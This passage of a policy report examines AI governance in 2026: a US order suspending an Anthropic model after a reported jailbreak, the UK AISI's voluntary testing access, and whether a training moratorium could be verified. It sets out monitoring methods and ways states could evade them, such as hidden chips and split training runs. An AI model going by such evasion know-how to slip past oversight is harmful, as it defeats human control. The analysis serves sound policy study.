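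David Sacks, giving the government's side of the dispute, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable's safeguards. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. According to Sacks, the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". A senior official told Fox Business that the company hadn't taken the request seriously enough (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

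Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the technique had found only a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could also find. Testers, including the US government and AISI, had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported that dozens of security practitioners also thought the controls were misguided. The public evidence supports Anthropic, though the government may have had evidence that it didn't share.

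Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessing models was CAISI's job. S&P Global (2026) doesn't report what CAISI found or whether it recommended the controls. Kessler also confirmed that no other departments had reviewed the decision, and said that none had to.

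CAISI's work is better documented at the end of the episode. Officials had told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it dealt with their security concerns, according to Fortune (2026). The company built a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, although it also flags harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

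If that is an accurate summary, CAISI thought well of the safeguards that had alarmed the rest of the government. The two positions are compatible, since strong safeguards can still have one serious weakness. But CAISI's favorable view suggests that its testing did more to end the ban than to start it. Trump's June order had also divided responsibility for testing among several national security agencies, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* explains, so CAISI was only one of the advisers.

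### What the June order could and couldn't stop

The June order is good evidence against the claim that governments have no practical way to stop a frontier model. It worked because Anthropic is an American company, kept the weights on servers it controlled, and obeyed. Commerce could not have recalled an open-weight model.

The order also came after the model was finished. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) objects that release restrictions don't slow frontier development. Allied governments and their cyber defenders also lost access, though they were presumably among the people Washington least needed to worry about.

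Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". This is probably right if a single narrow jailbreak is enough to justify a recall, because no one has yet made a model immune to jailbreaks. The company said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law with a fair and transparent process.

The threat of another order has made voluntary cooperation less voluntary in the United States. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the June framework. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* reports that the White House asked OpenAI later that month to limit GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners, and that the company agreed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) quotes Sam Altman telling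 employees that this was "not our preferred long term model".

Officials say the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", as quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful*. But CNBC's sources said the government now had to approve the lists of partners who get early access, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. Anthropic and OpenAI could reasonably assume that refusing a request might lead to an order.

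AISI can't rely on any comparable threat. The American approach has its own large gap. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reports that the review process agreed in August covers only closed models. Open-weight models need an early review most, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

### Would European powers have helped?

In June the Commission could not yet enforce the EU AI Office's right of access to models, so the EU was in much the same position as Britain. Chatham House reports that Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, but that this access ended within days because of the American order.

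In September, when the Commission's powers were already in force, Anthropic gave ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, Mythos 5, even though the newer Mythos 5.1 was already in use in America. The AI Act applies to models that companies offer in the EU, so it may not cover a model available only to American organisations. Strong powers over the European market might then give regulators no more warning than AISI gets by asking, at least until the company wants to sell the model in Europe.

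### The argument over a British law

British ministers have considered giving AISI a legal basis. The Tony Blair Institute described a bill that DSIT was drafting to make companies' voluntary commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which would have given its testers some independence from ministers. Britain still has no such law. Lord Tarassenko proposed a legal basis for AISI in the moratorium debate of January 2026.

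A law that merely established AISI by statute would stop a future minister from quietly closing it, but wouldn't give its testers access to any more models. A right of access would let them insist on seeing models before release. A power to halt deployment would make somebody in government responsible for release decisions, which AISI's founders avoided. *Guardrails for growth*, a paper from MPs, treats access and the power to stop as separate gaps. It also calls for controls on training and internal use, and better protection for whistleblowers, who may know of dangers their employer hasn't disclosed to the testers.

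Pressure for a law grew after the Hugging Face attack in July. In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Chi Onwurah, questioned whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She also asked what companies had to report after such an incident, and why the government was confident in companies' own testing. Trump's AI task force said in October that developers must report security incidents, but in November *Guardrails for growth* still listed mandatory reporting among Britain's gaps.

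The UK government has promised narrower measures than a law on frontier AI. On 12 October it announced a package of defences in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) says the package includes minor legislative changes and new incident response. A parliamentary committee had called for a dedicated AI bill in September, but Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come first.

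There is a decent argument for Burnham's order. The MPs concede that most of the leading models are developed by firms in the United States and China, outside Britain's legal reach. A British right of access might not have helped in September, because Anthropic would have faced a demand from London and a contrary request from Washington. Britain could have kept Mythos 5.1 off the British market, but the model wasn't on sale there anyway. It could also have fined Anthropic's British business, but that might have provoked the White House into withholding more.

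The argument is weaker as a reason to have no law at all. International principles don't oblige a company to hand over a model, and agreeing on them could take years. A British law would still bind a company that wanted British customers and had no foreign government telling it to refuse. The MPs recommend domestic legislation alongside a global convention, and are now taking evidence on the convention. Burnham may also find it easier to persuade other countries that independent experts should check frontier models if his own experts have a right to do so.

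### What voluntary access gains and what it risks

Defenders of the present system can point to what AISI has achieved through voluntary cooperation. Developers have shown it unfinished models and removed safeguards for its tests, and they might be less open with an inspector who could fine them. Cooperation can also start immediately, while a law takes time to pass and may be written around models that are obsolete by then. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and attracting skilled technical staff for less than companies pay. Some of these staff might not want to become regulators, although nobody has tested this.

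AISI depends on companies for access, so it has a reason to avoid embarrassing them. Its public record is fairly reassuring. AISI published its unflattering results on GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks, and OpenAI still let it test GPT-6.2 Astra before release. But outsiders can't see what AISI chose not to publish, and a single refusal by a company can keep it from testing a model before anyone uses it.

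Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making AISI less dependent on early access by giving it more to do. For example, it could help set the standards that British testing firms must meet to check AI in essential services. This would be useful, but ministers wouldn't learn much from it about the next frontier model.

A related concern is that people move between government and the companies. In her letter, Onwurah also objected to Matt Clifford's position. Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it on AI. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked how the government would protect commercially valuable information.

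ARIA doesn't test models for AISI, so the case is not evidence that anyone has softened a test. Testers still face a temptation to do so, because the companies they examine can pay far more than AISI does. Requiring staff to wait before joining such a company would reduce the temptation but make AISI a less attractive place to work. Refusing to hire from the companies would be worse, because few other people know how developers build frontier models.

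Parliament has also had trouble examining AISI. In a letter of 7 September to AISI's director, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that AISI had left its request for a meeting unconfirmed for almost two months. The date AISI then offered fell in a parliamentary recess. A law requiring AISI to report to Parliament might do more for public confidence than a right to enter laboratories.

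Ministers could choose something between friendly testers and a powerful regulator. Britain's air accident investigators can compel people to provide evidence, but their job is to prevent further accidents, not to punish anyone. AISI could have a similar right to see models and incident records, while someone else decided on penalties. Somebody would still need the authority to delay a launch when the developer disagreed.

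## Could a moratorium be enforced, and what would it cost?

Lord Tarassenko told the House of Lords in January 2026 that a moratorium would be "unenforceable". He had come to this view after talking with colleagues at AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI research centre, but didn't explain it in the four minutes he had to speak. Lord Markham, who pointed to North Korea's bomb, reasoned that superintelligent AI would be "much easier to hide" than a nuclear weapons programme, according to Hansard.

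No one can test that claim directly, because no one knows what it would take to build a superintelligence. But developers know a good deal about what it takes to train a frontier model, and a moratorium would have to start with that training.

### How large is a frontier training run?

President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report training runs of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the size at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The equipment needed for a run of that size depends on a few other numbers.

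| Input | Value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Useful work per chip | 4 × 10^14 operations a second | Meta reported about this rate when it trained Llama 3 on Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024 |
| Length of the run | 90 days | An assumption, since developers can choose to take longer |
| Power per chip | 1.4 kilowatts | Nvidia rates its eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or almost 1.3 per chip, and cooling adds some more |
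| Yearly gain in efficiency | Threefold | Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given result was halving about every eight months |

Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so each chip does roughly 3.1 × 10^21 operations during the run. The developer therefore needs about 32,000 chips, which together draw 45 megawatts, as much as about 140,000 average British homes. Newer chips do more work per watt and would lower both figures somewhat.

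A site that size is hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, because their cooling equipment makes them look different from other buildings. They assume about one kilowatt per chip, so the example would draw about 32 megawatts, roughly three times that threshold.

For a large training run today, Lord Markham's comparison with nuclear weapons is backwards, at least on energy. By a rough calculation, a plant with efficient centrifuges could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year using an average of about 30 kilowatts, less than a thousandth of the power the training run uses.

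His argument about the future is stronger. If efficiency triples every year, the same result will take a ninth of the computation after two years, or about 3,600 chips and 5 megawatts. The run would drop below the satellites' limit after about 16 months. A treaty that fixed its threshold at 10^26 operations would also permit more over time. After two years, a developer could stay within the threshold and train a model that would have taken nine times as much computation at the start.

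A government that wanted to cheat could complete the original run in one year instead of two, using about 7,900 chips and 11 megawatts. It could also divide the run among several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that as distributed training methods improve, sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run. Seven such sites could do the run in the example, each drawing less than 7 megawatts.

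MIRI's draft treaty sets a limit of 10^24 operations, which 320 chips could perform in 90 days on less than half a megawatt. Satellites would not detect a facility that small, so the strictest proposal is also the hardest to police from outside. Inspectors could enforce it only if they knew where the chips were.

### Finding the chips

Koopmanschap and Barten, who work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, divide enforcement into three jobs. Governments have to stop declared data centres from breaking the rules, keep new chips from being diverted, and find hidden chips. They conclude that the first two jobs remain manageable as the permitted amount of computation falls, but that finding hidden chips becomes impossible.

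New chips are easy to track because so few companies can make them. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, and only three firms make the fast memory used with them. Secretly building a rival factory is not feasible today. Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore register every chip before it shipped, and governments could stop production if they lost track of the chips.

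The main gap in enforcement is the chips that already exist. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch had located the buildings for only 15% of the total. The example run would use one in every 630 chips, so if governments failed to find 1% of the world's chips, those would be enough for six such runs at once.

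Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies would presumably do better, but they would also face people trying to hide their sites. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) found that a state could in principle put the equivalent of 100,000 H100s under the sea, but that construction would be conspicuous and maintenance difficult. This is only mildly reassuring, because the paper also found that it would be easier to hide the chips in a mine, and easier still in an ordinary industrial building.

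### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors can't tell what a data centre is for just by finding it. A nuclear inspector can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that permitted and forbidden computations leave no physical traces that distinguish them. Inspectors therefore need some way to monitor the computations themselves.

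| Method | What it can establish | How ready it is | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip register | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Could begin with declarations and factory records | Chips sold before it started |
| Inspections and cameras | Whether the declared chips are there and stay there | Ready now, if governments admit inspectors | They don't show what the chips compute |
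| Monitoring of power and network traffic | Whether a site's activity looks like training | Gives clues now | A determined state could disguise the pattern |
| Rerunning declared work | Whether a site's log of its activity is true | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Neither side wants to hand over its code |
| Checks built into chips | What a chip is doing, or whether it may run at all | Still in research and development | Older chips don't have them |
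| Whistleblowers | Almost anything an employee knows | Ready now, with plenty of precedent | They need protection, which some states won't give |

Some of these methods come from nuclear inspectors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking a finished data centre against its design, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear sites, to make sure there are no hidden rooms full of chips.

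Other proposals exploit a difference between training a model and running it. Thousands of chips training one model constantly exchange large amounts of data about how to adjust its weights, while chips that only answer users' questions send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips and restricting the connections between groups, so that the chips could still serve customers but couldn't efficiently take part in a large training run. Inspectors would need to check the cables, which they could do without seeing any code. This idea is among the more promising because it requires only small changes to existing equipment.

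The most ambitious plan is to build enforcement into each chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a second processor, sealed with the AI chip in a tamper-proof case, which could confirm the chip's rough location, limit the total computation in a training run or block work that broke the rules. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Later papers are more cautious. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals rely on technology that does "not yet exist at governance grade", including metering on the chip and mathematical proof of what a developer trained. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the full version would mostly go into new chips, while older ones would stay in use for years with few or no guarantees.

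Engineers are still making progress on the problem that neither side would trust a monitoring device built by the other. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all data entering and leaving a group of chips without a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still have to work out whether the record showed a violation.

MIRI's draft offers a crude answer to most of these technical problems. If inspectors can't tell what a set of chips is doing, the owner has to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stay off, as Scher and colleagues explain. This would be expensive, since it would also stop the permitted uses, but it means a moratorium doesn't have to wait for better chips.

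Scher and Thiergart conclude that verification is probably feasible even at short notice, given strong political will and access for inspectors, although most of their methods need years of work first. The leading papers come largely from groups that want a treaty, so their admissions about what isn't ready deserve more weight than their optimism. The papers also mostly leave politics aside. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, assess only technical feasibility, not whether the US government would allow Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

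### Stolen models and better algorithms

A halt on training would leave existing models in place, and anyone who copied their weights could run them without the 32,000 chips needed for training. Running a large model can take as little as one server. A thief could also train the stolen model further, and if this took 1% as much computation as the original run, 320 chips could finish it in 90 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore want developers to start securing weights against theft well before any agreement, and inspectors to watch the data centres that hold them. These measures would not contain open-weight models, whose weights are already public.

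Better algorithms would weaken a moratorium more slowly. The threefold yearly gain in the example comes from research, much of which needs only small experiments, and MIRI's treaty would restrict that research too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that researchers are obeying restrictions, including search warrants, reviews of training code and ordinary intelligence gathering. Some aren't ready, and Scher accepts that others may prove undesirable.

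Restrictions would help even if they only slowed efficiency gains from a tripling every year to a tripling every two years. The example run would then still need about 10,700 chips and 15 megawatts after two years, enough to detect by satellite. But these restrictions would be the most intrusive part of any moratorium, because the police would be investigating what people study. Many people who support a limit on giant data centres would probably object.

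### What earlier treaties suggest

In the Lords, supporters of a moratorium cited past treaties to argue that it could be enforced. Lord Hunt mentioned a nuclear treaty from the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Baroness Foster said Geoffrey Hinton had also suggested chemical weapons as the model. Lord Clement-Jones cited the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the gases that damage the ozone layer. He said, wrongly, that every country signed it within two years. Two dozen countries signed in September 1987, and not every country had ratified it until 2009.

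| Agreement | How visible cheating is | Who has to take part | What a cheat gains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Very, because instruments detect the gases in the air | Nearly every country | Some money, since substitutes exist |
| US–Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | Fairly, because missiles and bases are large | Two countries | A military advantage, though not a decisive one |
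| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Large stockpiles are visible, small batches are not | Nearly every country | A weapon that well-armed states have little use for |
| AI moratorium | Large data centres are visible, small runs and research are not | The US and China at first, then more countries as training gets cheaper | Possibly a decisive lead |

The Montreal Protocol worked well partly because it required so little of its members. Violations could also be detected in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists found that emissions of a banned gas were rising again. They soon traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell. An AI moratorium couldn't be monitored this way, because a secret training run releases nothing into the air.

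By 2023, governments had destroyed every stockpile they had declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Syria used chemical weapons after it joined in 2013. The treaty can survive a few violations because a small secret stock of nerve gas doesn't give its owner control of the world. An AI moratorium might fail after a single violation if its supporters are right about superintelligence.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is the closest precedent for an AI moratorium because it required only two mutually suspicious rivals to agree. They let each other's inspectors into military sites and destroyed almost 2,700 missiles. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of cheating. An AI agreement that lasted as long would give researchers three decades, although it would be harder to monitor.

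The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, a less encouraging precedent that didn't come up in the debate. The convention has no inspections, and biological research, like computation, looks much the same whether or not it is legal.

### How long would an agreement last?

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival powers in which the follower is six months behind the leader. At the start, the follower gets about 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader halts alone, those ideas run out, and the follower takes 12 months to catch up instead of six. *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that in June David Sacks put the American lead over China at six to nine months. If Gan is right about how much followers copy, China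 could take longer than that lead suggests to catch up after a lone American halt.

If both countries halt, both benefit from the lower risk of catastrophe, but each is tempted to carry on in secret. The agreement holds while a country that discovers cheating still has time to respond. Gan assumes that both sides keep building data centres and that computing power doubles every six months, so that time shrinks. The country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up in secret at the start of the pause, but less than six by the end of the second year. In Gan's main example, the agreement stops being worth keeping after 18.9 months.

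Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement from 18.9 months to 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Joint safety research that both sides can verify extends the original 18.9 months to 25.5. Two evenly matched countries would find an agreement harder to sustain, because a follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months.

These results are a problem for the AI Futures Project, whose plan includes a five-year pause from 2035 to 2040. On Gan's figures, the agreement would fail less than a third of the way through unless monitoring became much cheaper or governments also slowed the growth in computing power. MIRI's draft treaty would address that growth directly by capping chip production. Gan assumes most of the inputs or takes them from the AI Futures Project's own scenario, so the exact dates mean little. The conclusion that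 a halt becomes more fragile as data centres grow is more robust.

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, doubts that such an agreement would ever begin. It argues that the major powers wouldn't trust each other or open their best technology to inspection. Even if they detected cheating, they could do nothing about "recalcitrant governments of sufficient size and power".

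The last point is too strong. Although nobody could arrest the government of China or the United States, the other side could respond to cheating by resuming its own development. That is the penalty in Gan's model, and it was the main one in nuclear arms control. The threat deters a government only if it prefers a joint halt to a race. The group is more persuasive about the difficulty of starting a moratorium. When it tried to promote a neutral international body for identifying who was behind cyberattacks, it found that governments' unwillingness to commit was a bigger obstacle than not knowing what to do. Gan also finds that a race remains a stable outcome, so the model shows that cooperation is possible but doesn't predict it.

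### Benefits delayed

There are few good estimates of what a halt would cost. The cost is the additional value of models that nobody has built yet, but the best-known forecasts of AI's economic value mostly cover tools like those that existed when the forecasts were made, which most moratorium proposals would leave in use. In 2023 Goldman Sachs expected generative AI to raise global output by 7% over ten years, while the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American productivity by less than 1% over a similar period.

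A moratorium could also lead to more deaths. If more capable AI would prevent 1% of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, each year of delay would mean 600,000 more deaths, and at 5% it would mean three million. Nobody knows the right percentage, but it could be low for a short halt if clinical trials, not a shortage of ideas, hold medicine back.

The economist Charles Jones published a model in 2024 of how much risk would be worth taking for such gains. In it, AI makes people far richer but carries a small chance of extinction every year. People who keep getting substantial satisfaction from extra wealth should accept a total risk of about one in three. With a modest change in that assumption, so that extra wealth matters less to those who are already rich, they should accept only a few per cent or none. But if AI also halved death rates, even these more cautious people should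 accept about one in four, because they would be weighing the lives AI could save against the lives it could end. An advocate of a moratorium can reply that the model leaves out future generations, who would gain nothing from getting AI sooner but would never exist if humanity died out.

Advocates of a moratorium also reply that a halt can be reversed, while a catastrophe may not be. This argument is strong for a short halt but weaker for one lasting decades, because many people alive now would die before the benefits of AI arrived.

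### A rush at the end, and an advantage for cheats

A pause on training doesn't automatically stop companies from buying chips. If computing power kept doubling every six months during a five-year pause, it would grow about 1,000-fold. Gan assumes that research speeds up with the square root of computing power, so development could restart at about 32 times its earlier pace. Progress that would have taken 32 months might then take one, giving regulators little chance to catch problems.

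Campaigners answer that the cap on chip production would prevent most of the build-up, and that governments could raise the limit on training in small steps instead of lifting it all at once. Safety researchers would also have used the time. In Gan's calibration, one year of their work cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%, although that number comes from a scenario, not from measurements. However, the cap would also limit the existing AI services that campaigners promise to protect, because they run on the same chips.

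Cheating could make the world more dangerous than having no agreement. If honest countries stopped and one dishonest country continued, the dishonest country would end up with the most capable system. Even milder rules can backfire when only one country adopts them. Gan finds that some limits on the leading country's pace reduce the risk from its own systems but increase the risk for the world, because they let the follower catch up just as the technology becomes most dangerous. This is a reason to be careful with national speed limits such as those Amodei proposes, though the result depends on the follower racing at full speed.

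The Internet Governance Project argues that an effective halt would require surveillance and control of computing around the world, a drawback economists rarely consider. To monitor today's frontier training runs, inspectors could probably limit themselves to a few thousand data centres. As training became cheaper, they would have to inspect smaller and smaller ones, so enforcing a long moratorium would mean either much more surveillance or accepting some missed violations.

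### Where Washington and Beijing stood in late 2026

By early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had agreed to a binding halt, and only the United States had clearly rejected one. *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reports that Trump told reporters in Ireland in September that guardrails were possible, but blamed "negative forces" for bringing up "things that won’t happen". Later that month, Gold (2026) reported in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said on Fox News that a company that believed its own technology was unsafe could stop without being forced to. A Chinese news report of the interview, 凤凰网's *白宫反问AI公司：既然你们觉得危险，为什么不自己停？* (2026), adds that Kratsios wanted to talk to China about avoiding shared risks.

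Vice President Vance has been less certain. When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. His objection is to a unilateral pause, and good verification would partly address it.

Chinese officials talk much more readily about keeping AI under control, but they have not offered to stop developing it. When Amodei called in September for a slowdown and continued limits on selling advanced chips to China, a foreign ministry spokesperson criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). The chip limits make it harder to persuade Chinese officials to accept an agreement, because they can easily see a pause as another way to keep China behind.

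In November an article in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could produce AI that had goals in conflict with people's and threatened human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that the article didn't call for slowing down and that some readers take it as the journal's own view. Chinese companies are still pressing ahead. Zhipu, a leading developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

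The United States and China have agreed on more limited measures. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, they decided to hold a dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round due in November, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day he said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one of them was that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

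Amodei has since said of a truly global, verifiable pause that included China, "then yes, we should do it", though he thought it very unlikely to happen. The News International's *Anthropic CEO's global AI pause proposal draws response from China* (2026) reports that when journalists asked the Chinese foreign ministry about this on 8 December, its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, neither accepted nor rejected a pause. She called for a global framework based on "broad consensus" and for prompt measures to keep AI from getting out of control. Xi had also asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety when he met Trump in Shenzhen. The official Chinese account of that meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention limits on training, chip declarations or inspections.
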